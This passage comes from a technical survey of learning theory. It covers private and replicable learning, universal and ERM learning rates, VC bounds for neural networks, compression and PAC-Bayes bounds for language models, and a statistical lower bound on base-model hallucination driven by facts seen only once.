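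Beimel and colleagues show that if only the labels are confidential, a private learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than a non-private one. When whole examples are confidential, unlabelled data help. The private learners in *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* (2014) need labels only in proportion to the VC dimension, although the number of unlabelled examples they need grows with the length of an object's description.

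On an infinite domain, privacy can make learning impossible. A class H has no private learner at any sample size if its Littlestone dimension is infinite. This dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force by presenting objects one at a time and revealing each label after the learner predicts it, always keeping some hypothesis in H consistent with the labels so far. Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1, but they cannot be learned privately. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite because the opponent can always choose a number between the largest object with label 1 and the smallest with label 0, and declare the prediction wrong.

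### Replicability

A learner is replicable if two runs on independent samples, using the same random bits, output the same classifier with probability at least 1 − ρ. This too requires a finite Littlestone dimension, as Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*. For finite classes in the realizable setting, they prove that replicability can raise the number of examples from order (log|H| + log(1/δ))/ε to at least

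(log|H|)^(3/2) / ε,

up to logarithmic factors. This is a theorem about some classes, not all. Their objects lie on d circles of k points each, and every hypothesis gives label 1 to about half of each circle. Turning each half-circle by at most one step rarely changes the labels in a sample that is too small, so a replicable learner usually gives the same output for both targets. Repeating such steps leads to targets that differ widely but share an output, which can't be accurate for all of them. On these distributions a replicable learner succeeds with order (log|H|)^(3/2)/(ρε) examples, again up to logarithms, so a larger lower bound would need a different construction. In the agnostic setting the dependence on log|H| is quadratic.

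A weaker requirement avoids the Littlestone dimension. Pointwise replicability asks only that, for each fixed object, the two runs give the same label with probability at least 1 − ρ. Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, shows that for every class of finite dimension d ≥ 1 on a countable domain, the agnostic sample complexity is then of order

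d/(ρ²ε²) + log(1/δ)/ε²,

for ε, δ and ρ below 1/10. At ρ = 0.05 the dimension term is 400 times as large as without the requirement, up to constants, while the confidence term does not change.

The noisy-coin family explains the factor 1/ρ². With the random bits fixed, the prediction at one of the d points must switch from 0 to 1 as the bias of the labels there moves from about −ε to ε. As before, n examples determine this bias only to within about √(d/n), so over a range of biases of that width, two samples often lead to different predictions. The random bits can move this range, but the disagreement can stay below ρ at every bias only if the range fills at most a fraction of order ρ of the interval. Hence √(d/n) is at most of order ρε, and n is at least of order d/(ρ²ε²).

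## Why error on one fixed distribution can fall faster

The rare-points family changes with the sample size n, since each rare point has a probability of about 1/n. But when someone keeps collecting data from one source, the distribution stays the same as n grows.

Take ten rare points of probability p each, and a common point that has the remaining probability and a known label. The learner memorises the labels it sees and guesses the rest by coin flips. By the earlier formula for rare points, its expected error is

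10 · p · ½(1 − p)ⁿ = 5p(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of each rare point | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.000002 | below 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.0018 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 0.00018 |

Each row is part of a learning curve, which gives the expected risk on one distribution as a function of n. Every row falls exponentially once n is well above 1/p, but the largest entry in each column falls only as 1/n. At n = 1,000 the worst choice is p = 0.001, which gives an error of 0.0018, and at any n the worst choice gives about 5/(en). The worst-case rate d/n therefore describes the upper envelope of the learning curves, which is the highest error at each n, and no single curve has to follow it.

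### Rates that hold for every distribution

In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet and colleagues ask how fast error can fall if every distribution may have its own constants. They call a class H universally learnable at rate R if some learner A has the following property: for every realizable distribution P there are constants C and c > 0 such that

E[ L(A(S)) ] ≤ C · R(cn) for every n.

In the worst-case theory, C and c must be the same for all P. The rate is optimal if, in addition, every learner has some fixed distribution on which its expected risk is at least a constant times R(cn) for infinitely many n.

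Their main theorem is that every class with at least three hypotheses has one of three optimal rates in the realizable setting: e⁻ⁿ, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. So, for example, no such class has an optimal rate of 1/n² or 1/√n.

Finite classes have the exponential rate. Let ε be the smallest positive risk of any hypothesis in H. A hypothesis with positive risk fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a consistent learner has expected risk of at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ. No faster rate is possible when H has at least three hypotheses, because some two of them agree at one point and disagree at another. If the distribution puts probability ½ on each of these points, the two-hypothesis argument behind the confidence term shows that, for at least one of the two targets, the learner's expected risk is at least 2⁻ⁿ/4 for infinitely many n.

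Thresholds on the real line have the rate 1/n, so fixing the distribution does not improve their rate. The class of all measurable functions on the line requires arbitrarily slow rates. For every learner and every function R(n) that goes to zero, some distribution keeps the expected risk at or above R(n) for infinitely many n.

A learner is universally consistent if, on every distribution, its expected risk approaches the lowest risk any classifier can achieve. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that such learners exist, including nearest-neighbour rules, which predict the majority label among the examples closest to the new object. But their risk can approach that minimum arbitrarily slowly, so nobody can say in advance how many examples they will need to get close to it.

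The memorising learner's error can fall slowly even on a single fixed distribution. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, studies the total probability of objects that have not appeared after n examples, Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ. If finitely many objects are equally likely, this falls exponentially. If the k-th most common object has probability proportional to 1/k^(1+α), it falls only as 1/n^(α/(1+α)), and the exponent approaches zero as α does. For α = 1, the learner's expected error is about 0.35/√n, or 3.5 per cent after 100 examples and 0.35 per cent after 10,000.

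### The trees that decide the rate

VC dimension does not determine which of the three rates a class has. Thresholds on the whole numbers and thresholds on the real line both have dimension 1, but only the first have the exponential rate. On the whole numbers, the learner puts its cut-off at the smallest number it has seen with label 0, and predicts 1 everywhere if it has seen no 0. Let m be the smallest number that has positive probability and label 0. The risk is zero once the sample contains m, so the expected risk is at most (1 − P(m))ⁿ. This argument does not carry over to the real line, where there may be no smallest such number.

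Bousquet and colleagues express the difference through infinite trees. A Littlestone tree has an object at each node and two branches below it, one for each label. For every finite path from the root, some hypothesis in H must give all the labels along it. The opponent in the definition of the Littlestone dimension can follow this tree and, if it is infinite, force a mistake in every round forever.

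Thresholds on the real line have an infinite tree, because there is another number between any two. Thresholds on the whole numbers have trees of every finite depth but no infinite one. Once some number m gets label 0, only finitely many cut-offs remain, so the part of the tree below that branch must end. The opponent can force any finite number of mistakes by starting with a large enough m, but not infinitely many.

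When H has no infinite Littlestone tree, the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of examples that H can fit. Bousquet and colleagues turn this strategy into a learner with an exponential rate by running it on separate batches of the sample and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. If each batch is large enough that the strategy usually makes its last mistake within it, the probability that the vote fails is exponentially small in the number of batches. The required batch size depends on P, so the constant c does too.

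A second kind of tree distinguishes classes with a 1/n rate from those with arbitrarily slow rates. In a VCL (Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone) tree, a node at level k holds k objects and has 2^k branches, one for each way of labelling them. Every finite path must again agree with some hypothesis, so each path contains shattered sets of growing size.

- If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, the optimal rate is e⁻ⁿ.
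- If H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, it is 1/n.
- If H has an infinite VCL tree, H requires arbitrarily slow rates.

Even a class of infinite VC dimension can be learned at the exponential rate. Let the domain consist of separate blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points, and let each hypothesis in H give label 1 to some points of a single block and 0 to everything else. H shatters every block, so for any number of examples some distribution keeps the expected error at or above ¼. But on any one distribution, all the points with label 1 lie in one finite block. A learner that predicts 1 only for points it has seen with label 1 makes no errors once it has seen them all, and the chance that it has not yet done so falls exponentially with the number of examples.

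Such examples depend on what counts as realizable. Antos and Lugosi obtain exponential rates with the same learner for the class of all finite sets of real numbers, but they require the target to belong to the class. Bousquet and colleagues require only that the class contain hypotheses of arbitrarily small risk, which also allows distributions with an infinite sequence of points labeled 1. The class has an infinite VCL tree, so under this definition the rate is arbitrarily slow.

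### When one distribution stays hard

Antos and Lugosi asked which classes allow a single distribution to be hard at infinitely many sample sizes. They call a sequence aₙ a strong minimax lower bound if, for every learner, there is a fixed distribution on which the learner's expected error is at least aₙ for infinitely many n.

For thresholds, they let the objects be uniform on [0, 1] and draw the cut-off at random from the same interval. If the cut-off falls between a new object's nearest neighbours in the sample on either side, the sample labels are the same whichever side of the new object the cut-off is on, so the learner can't tell which label is correct. Averaged over cut-offs, this case alone gives an expected error of at least 1/(2(n + 2)).

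Unlike in the rare-points family, the random choice of cut-off doesn't depend on n. This still doesn't show that the error falls slowly for any one fixed cut-off, because a different set of cut-offs could account for the average error at each n. Antos and Lugosi show that this happens with another class, in which each hypothesis gives label 1 to a single whole number. For a suitable random target, the average error is at least of order n^(−5/2) at every n, yet for every fixed target a suitable learner's error falls exponentially.

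Thresholds avoid the problem because the error counted above is never more than about four times its mean over cut-offs. By the reverse Markov inequality, it exceeds half its mean for at least about one cut-off in seven, whatever n is. Because this fraction doesn't shrink to zero as n grows, some cut-off must have error above half the mean at infinitely many n. A sharper version of this step gives almost the full mean, and therefore a strong lower bound of nearly 1/(2n).

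Half-spaces in k dimensions contain k independent copies of this problem. If a segment is placed on each coordinate axis, away from the origin, a half-space can cut each of the k segments at any chosen point, and learning where one cut lies does not help locate the others. The strong lower bound is then nearly k/(2n). In 100 dimensions, for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which its expected error is close to 50/n or higher for infinitely many sample sizes n, while the best worst-case guarantee is 101/n. Measuring error on one fixed distribution, instead of on the worst distribution for each n, therefore improves the bound by at most a factor of about two here.

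Antos and Lugosi found that VC dimension doesn't decide the matter in general, and left open what does. Bousquet, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, answered the question with a tree that has the same number D of objects at every node. The VCL dimension of H is the largest D for which H has an infinite tree of this kind. It is 0 if H has no infinite Littlestone tree, and it never exceeds the VC dimension. If D is finite, some learner satisfies

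expected error ≤ 8D/n + C · e^(−cn)

on every realizable distribution, where only C and c depend on the distribution. Conversely, every learner has a fixed distribution on which its expected error is at least D/(100n) for infinitely many n.

The two terms separate the part of a class's difficulty that persists as n grows from the part that soon becomes negligible. Suppose the domain consists of 1,000 isolated points and the real line, and H combines every labelling of the points with every threshold on the line. The VC dimension is 1,001, so the worst-case error is at least about 184/n. But a path through an infinite tree can use each isolated point only once, after which only thresholds remain, so the VCL dimension is 1. On any fixed distribution, the error is eventually of order 1/n, and the 1,000 points affect only the exponential term.

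The lower bound comes from combining infinitely many rare-points problems in one distribution. The construction follows a random path down the tree and gives each of the D points at level k a probability pₖ, where pₖ falls extremely fast as k grows. When n is about 1/pₖ, a given point at level k is missing from the sample with probability about 1/e, and the sample is unlikely to contain anything from deeper levels that would reveal its label. The learner has to guess the missing labels, so its expected error is of order D·pₖ, or D/n. Each level gives one sample size at which the distribution is hard. With a more careful construction, Bousquet and colleagues make the distribution of the objects depend only on H and not on the learner, so unlabelled data can't help a learner beat this bound either.

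### The rates of ERM

In the realizable setting, ERM's worst-case error rate is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, but on fixed distributions its rate can be much further from the best one. Hanneke and Xu (2024) find four possible rates for ERM on fixed distributions in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, judging each class by its worst ERM rule.

- ERM has the rate e⁻ⁿ exactly when H is finite.
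- For some infinite classes the rate is 1/n. Thresholds on the whole numbers are an example. Suppose every label is 1 and the learner puts its cut-off just above the largest number it has seen. It errs whenever a new number exceeds all the earlier ones. If the number i has probability 2⁻ⁱ, this happens with probability about 0.7/n.
- For other classes of finite VC dimension the rate is log(n)/n. In the class of single whole numbers, the learner may choose any number it hasn't seen, and can keep choosing the most probable one. As in the example where a proper learner had to collect nearly all of N points, finding the last of them costs an extra logarithm.
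- When the VC dimension is infinite, ERM is arbitrarily slow, or does not converge at all.

Whether the rate is 1/n or log(n)/n depends on an infinite version of the star number. The rate is log(n)/n if there are blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points such that, for each point in a block, some hypothesis differs from the target at that point but agrees with it on the rest of the block and on all earlier blocks. Half-planes have this property because they can cut off single points of a circle. Other ERM rules for the same class may do better. For example, the support vector machine is an ERM rule whose expected error on half-planes is of order 1/n.

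### Noisy labels

The worst-case rate √(d/n) for noisy labels is also an envelope, and it comes from labels whose bias γ shrinks as n grows. For a single object with γ fixed at 0.05, a majority vote has an expected excess risk of about 1.6 per cent after 100 examples and less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000. If γ is instead chosen to maximize the excess risk at n = 1,000, it is about 0.012, and the excess risk is about 0.54 per cent.

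Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, determine the optimal rates when no assumption restricts the distribution, and these depend on the same trees. Finite classes have the rate e⁻ⁿ. For infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree, a learner can get arbitrarily close to this rate, for example with e^(−n/log n), but cannot attain it. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have the rate o(n^(−1/2)). This means that on every distribution the excess risk eventually becomes negligible compared with 1/√n, but no particular faster rate holds for all distributions. The reason is that one distribution can contain objects whose labels are closer and closer to fair coin flips, so as the sample grows, it keeps reaching new objects whose bias is only just detectable. Classes with an infinite VCL tree again have arbitrarily slow rates.

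*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) finds that ERM has only three possible rates: e⁻ⁿ for finite classes, o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow for classes of infinite VC dimension.

| Class | Best rate, realizable | ERM, realizable | Best rate, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three hypotheses | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
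| Thresholds on whole numbers | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Single whole numbers | e⁻ⁿ | log(n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Half-planes | 1/n | log(n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| All functions on the whole numbers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

Error on a fixed distribution can also fall faster than the worst-case rate in problems other than classification. Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, study a seller who must set a price after seeing what n earlier buyers were willing to pay. Earlier impossibility results for this problem used a different distribution for each n, each with only two possible values. On any one of those distributions, the seller's loss falls exponentially. But if the only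 assumption is that the best possible revenue is finite, no rate holds for all distributions.

### Early measurements

Before this theory existed, Cohn and Tesauro measured learning curves in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* to see whether average error stays below the worst-case guarantee. They trained networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units, which are half-space classifiers, on two tasks. In the majority task, the inputs were bits, and the correct output was 1 if more than half of them were 1. In the threshold task, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct output was 1 if their sum exceeded 25. They used training sets of between 40 and 500 examples, trained 20 networks at each size, and tested each network on 2,048 new examples.

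In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) found that the error fitted an exponential curve on the majority task and 1/n on the threshold task. For the threshold task, the squared correlation was 0.996 with the 1/n law and 0.943 with the exponential, and the curve lay within a small constant factor of the worst-case guarantee. Two harder tasks, which needed hidden units, showed the same contrast between bits and real numbers, though less clearly, as the curve for bits seemed to have a component that fell more slowly than an exponential. Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence for the explanation, current at the time, that exponential curves result from a gap between perfect classifiers and the next best ones.

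These results fit the pattern the three rates suggest. With 50-bit inputs there are only finitely many classifiers, while half-spaces on real inputs have an infinite Littlestone tree. But the theorem can't explain why the exponential shape was visible with so few examples. Some half-space differs from the majority function on just one of the 2⁵⁰ inputs, so the smallest positive risk ε is 2⁻⁵⁰, and the guarantee |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ is trivial until n is well above 10¹⁵. The exponential curve that Cohn and Tesauro measured must have come from something more specific about the task and the training method.

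### What a rate with unknown constants is worth

The same difficulty is the best argument for the worst-case view. A bound C · e^(−cn) whose constants depend on an unknown distribution guarantees nothing at any given n. With C = 1 and c = 10^(−6), it still allows an error of 0.37 after a million examples. The minimax lower bound also still applies at each n to learners with exponential rates. The memorising learner has such a rate on every distribution in the first table, but if we know only that there are ten rare points, the best guarantee for its expected error at n = 1,000 is still 0.0018.

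*Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* restates its result in the ε, δ form, which makes the missing information explicit. A number of examples of order D · log(1/δ)/ε is enough, provided it also exceeds a "kick-in time" that depends on the distribution. The learner may not be able to tell from the sample whether that time has passed. For example, a sample of 1,000 misses a point of probability 0.0001 about nine times in ten, and then nothing in the data shows that the point exists.

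Bousquet and colleagues reply that practitioners don't need the promise. They work with one source, can often collect more data, and measure the error on examples held out of training. This works well for measuring the current error. If a classifier makes no mistake on 459 fresh examples, we can be 99 per cent confident that its risk is below 1 per cent, whatever the distribution. But the test doesn't show how much training on another thousand examples would help. Universal rates are useful for comparing learners as data accumulate, and they reveal weaknesses of ERM that the worst-case theory hides. Someone who must fix a sample size before seeing any data needs either a worst-case guarantee or an assumption about the source.

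A middle position lets the constants depend on the distribution of the objects but not on the target. Brukhim, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning*, motivate it with a hospital that collects an archive of scans before anyone has decided what to detect in them. The hospital can study the scans, but its estimate of how many labels to buy must hold for whatever task it chooses later. With two labels, a class can be learned at some fixed rate in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This excludes the class built from blocks of growing size, despite its exponential rate. If the objects are spread over all the blocks, then for any n there is a target in a block so large that the sample covers very little of it.

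## What the bound means for neural networks

Modern neural networks often have far more weights (adjustable numbers) than training examples, and their VC dimension can be larger still. At that size, the lower bounds allow an error rate close to that of random guessing, yet these networks classify photographs and write text well. This is possible because the bounds concern the worst data source, and a photograph collection may be nothing like it. For facts that follow no pattern, however, the same kind of argument predicts errors that language models do make.

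### How many images a network can shatter

In a ReLU network, the most common kind, each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, bound the largest VC dimension d that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers can have. Unless L is nearly as large as W,

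c · WL · log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · WL · log W

for some constants c and C. The dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many labels. In their construction, n weights are binary fractions with m digits each. The input selects a weight and a digit, the later layers extract that digit, and the network outputs it as the label. Choosing the digits freely gives every labelling of m · n inputs. By their formula, 13 layers and 1,649,402 weights are enough to shatter about 16.5 million inputs.

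Those inputs are artificial, but networks can shatter ordinary photographs too. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) show that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k weights can produce any labelling of any n distinct points in k dimensions. To prove this, they place the points in order along a line and give each one a hidden unit that switches on just before it. We can then set the units' outgoing weights in the same order, so that each weight corrects the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier ones.

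A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has k = 3,072. A two-layer network with 1,649,402 weights can therefore shatter any 823,165 distinct images of that size. Suppose these images are equally likely and a learner receives 50,000 labelled examples. By the equal-mass argument, for some labelling its expected error is at least

½ (1 − 50,000/823,165) ≈ 47 per cent.

But the labelling used to prove the bound typically has no pattern, as if it were chosen by coin flips. The theorem does not imply that the labels "cat" and "dog" are assigned to photographs this way. As more photographs are collected from one source, the error also need not fall at the worst-case rate, because that rate describes only the upper envelope of the learning curves for different distributions.

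### The random-label experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared the two situations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several networks on the true labels, then trained the same networks with the same algorithm settings after replacing every training label with a random one. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common techniques for improving accuracy on new images.

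| Network | Weights | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

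Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

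Assigning labels at random is equivalent to drawing a labelling from the equal-mass hard family, with ten labels instead of two, so no learner can expect to get more than 10 per cent of the unseen labels right. The test accuracies near 10 per cent are therefore not evidence of a weakness in the networks.

The experiment does reveal a weakness in some explanations of why networks succeed. The Inception network had the same VC dimension, training algorithm and number of examples in both runs, but its test error was 14 per cent in one and 90 per cent in the other. An upper bound on test error that depends only on those three things has the same value for both runs, so it must be at least 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion for VC dimension, Rademacher complexity (which measures how well a class can fit random labels) and uniform stability (which measures how much one training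 example can change the result).

The experiment is also evidence that the networks training actually reaches do not form a much smaller class. If the ten classes are grouped into two sets of five, a random label is equally likely to fall in either set. If training can fit more than half of all two-way labellings of 50,000 images, then by Sauer's lemma, a standard counting result, the classifiers it can reach have a VC dimension of at least 25,000. With 50,000 examples, the classical guarantee for consistent hypotheses then gives no useful bound on the error.

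### Structure in the data and a preference in the learner

The two-layer network above can fit the 50,000 training labels while assigning any labels to the 10,000 test images. Some weight settings that fit the training set therefore classify every test image correctly, and others classify every one incorrectly. Their training error is the same, so high test accuracy requires a learner that favors some fitting hypotheses over others, and data on which the favored hypotheses predict well.

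For linear models, the source of the preference is known. If there are more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares. The algorithm's own updates produce this preference, so it doesn't have to be added deliberately. Many researchers suspect that training deep networks involves a similar preference for smooth or otherwise simple functions.

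Such a preference could also explain why larger networks often do better. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, review double descent. As the model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as the classical theory suggests, until the model is just large enough to fit all the training data. Beyond that size the error falls again. Mikhail Belkin's explanation is that a larger class contains smoother functions that fit the data, so a learner that picks the smoothest can find a better one. The VC dimension and the worst-case error increase throughout.

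No preference for some functions over others helps with every data source, as the no-free-lunch theorems show in general. For example, a preference for smooth functions doesn't help when images are labelled at random.

### Bounds that reward the preference

Some upper bounds depend on which hypothesis the learner chooses, as well as on the class. Before seeing the data, give every hypothesis h a prior probability π(h), with a total of at most 1. In the realizable setting, a hypothesis with risk above ε fits n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Allow each hypothesis its own ε, chosen so that this probability equals δ · π(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the sample satisfies

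L(h) ≤ ( ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The theorem holds for any prior, but the bound is low only if the learner finds a hypothesis that fits the data and has high prior probability.

Compression gives one such prior. Given a code for describing classifiers in which no description is the beginning of another, we can assign a classifier with a b-bit description the prior 2^(−b). The first term in the numerator is then 0.69b. Storing 1,649,402 weights at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the risk is then about 730, which is useless because risk never exceeds 1. The bound guarantees a risk below 10 per cent with 99 per cent confidence only if the description fits into about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes.

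This does not conflict with the lower bound, because a compression bound can be useful for only a small fraction of labellings. Fewer than 2^b classifiers have descriptions shorter than b bits, while 50,000 images have 2^50,000 two-way labellings. For all but about one in a thousand of these labellings, any classifier that fits takes at least 49,990 bits to describe. The bound is then at least 0.69, which is worse than guessing.

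If the hypothesis makes errors on the sample, a similar bound holds:

L(h) ≤ (error rate on the sample) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a classifier that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q for each prediction. The KL divergence between Q and the prior replaces ln(1/π(h)), and the bound gains a term of order log n. If many settings close to the trained weights work almost as well, Q can spread over all of them, which lowers the divergence.

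The prior matters even when the learner changes only the instructions given to a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that there are so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can give a useless bound on a small sample. Consider a prompt of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, tuned on 1,000 examples. If every prompt has the same prior probability, the square-root term in the bound is 0.54 at 99 per cent confidence. A prior that favours ordinary language, and gives each token of this prompt a probability of 1/10 on average, reduces the term to 0.24.

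### Bounds for language models, and doubts about them

A bound is called non-vacuous if it guarantees better performance than guessing. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained one in 2017 for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Researchers later obtained such bounds for large language models, but often only after altering the models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) argues that a 2024 bound for LLaMA 2 applies to a version with weights rounded to two bits and need not hold for the original model.

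*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bounds on a dictionary of features inside the model instead of the number of weights. The bounds apply to the average next-token prediction loss, measured in bits. A loss of b bits corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 2^(−b).

| Model | Measured loss | Bound, sample of 200,000 | Bound, sample of 32,000 | Loss from guessing |
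|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

For GPT-2 Small, the better bound guarantees a typical probability of about 1 in 29,000 for the correct token. Guessing gives 1 in 50,000, and the measured loss corresponds to 1 in 165. The guarantee is therefore non-vacuous but far too weak to account for the model's performance. Both models are small and old by current standards. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses a later stage of training, in which a model receives a reward for answers that can be checked automatically.

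Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that tighter bounds would explain why neural networks succeed. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class of functions to small differences between training error and risk, whatever distribution the data come from. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of an individual function, which depends on the code used to describe it, so a function with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. Compression bounds are theorems, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling the preference for simple functions "Occam's razor" hides a substantive assumption about the data, and that this assumption needs an explanation. They consider several, including that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple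 patterns in them.

The bounds remain valid despite this criticism. We can measure whether a short description fits a set of labels, and one fits real labels but not random ones. It remains unexplained why photographs and text allow such descriptions, and why gradient descent finds functions that have them.

### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow no pattern, so no preference built into a learner can help it predict them. Knowing a million people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help to guess someone else's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to derive a lower bound on the rate at which a language model produces plausible false statements, known as hallucinations. Their bound applies to a base model, which has been trained to imitate text but not to be helpful or truthful.

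They first relate writing to classification. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training text contains no errors. In the classification problem, half of the examples are valid statements, with the same relative frequencies as in the text, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. Any language model gives a classifier for this problem, which accepts a statement if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

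model's error rate ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is a measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the text give to the accepted statements. (It has nothing to do with the failure probability δ.)

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the classifier accepts has probability above 1/|E| under the model but only 1/(2|E|) in the classification problem, so it counts at least twice as much on the left side of the bound. If the valid statements that the classifier rejects have total probability B in the text, they have total probability B/2 in the classification problem. The model must give all rejected statements together a probability of at least B − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid statements, because each rejected statement has probability at most 1/|E|, and the rest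 goes to errors.

Classifying birthdays as valid or invalid is a problem with a high VC dimension. If each of M people has one valid date, the class of possible answers shatters a set containing one candidate date for each person, so its dimension is at least M. It can't be larger, because any larger set would contain two dates for the same person, and those can't both be valid.

Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text and the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a wrong date with average probability k/365. Each kind of mistake has weight ½, so the classifier's total error is ½ for every k. The inequality doubles this to 1. The model's error rate is therefore at least roughly the missing mass, the probability that a new birthday statement is about someone absent from the training text.

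The missing mass can be estimated by the share of training examples that concern a fact seen exactly once. A fact with probability p appears exactly once among N examples with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Summing over all facts and dividing by N gives the expected share, Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1), which is also the expected missing mass after N − 1 examples. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

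In the full theorem, the model may also answer "I don't know", and the bound holds with probability at least 99 per cent over the random facts and the training data. For birthdays, with s the share of examples that concern a fact seen once,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of them. The percentage is a share of training examples, counting repetitions, and the correction terms are not always small. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the theorem gives a lower bound of 8 per cent for a million examples and 15 per cent for ten million. At the larger size, some calibrated learner has an error rate of at most about 20.4 per cent, so the estimate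 is close to the best possible.

This bound holds for any distribution of questions, provided the answers are random, whereas a minimax bound is proved by finding a bad distribution. Assuming random answers is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for the labels of photographs.

### Assumptions and objections

The theorem requires that answers be independent of one another and that each question have one correct answer, with only one way to write it. It therefore does not cover what *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules. For example, a model can add two numbers that it has never seen together. The theorem also does not cover facts that are repeated in training text, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain,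 because models have often produced them even though most publications are mentioned several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network may store titles less well than a database does.

The calibration assumption excludes a model that always answers "I don't know". Such a model makes no errors, but it does not imitate text in which people state birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if the calibration error δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its training loss, so a well-trained base model should have a small δ. Later training can change this. They also reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a system could answer from a fixed database and abstain on everything else.

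Experiments support the role of calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which the hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

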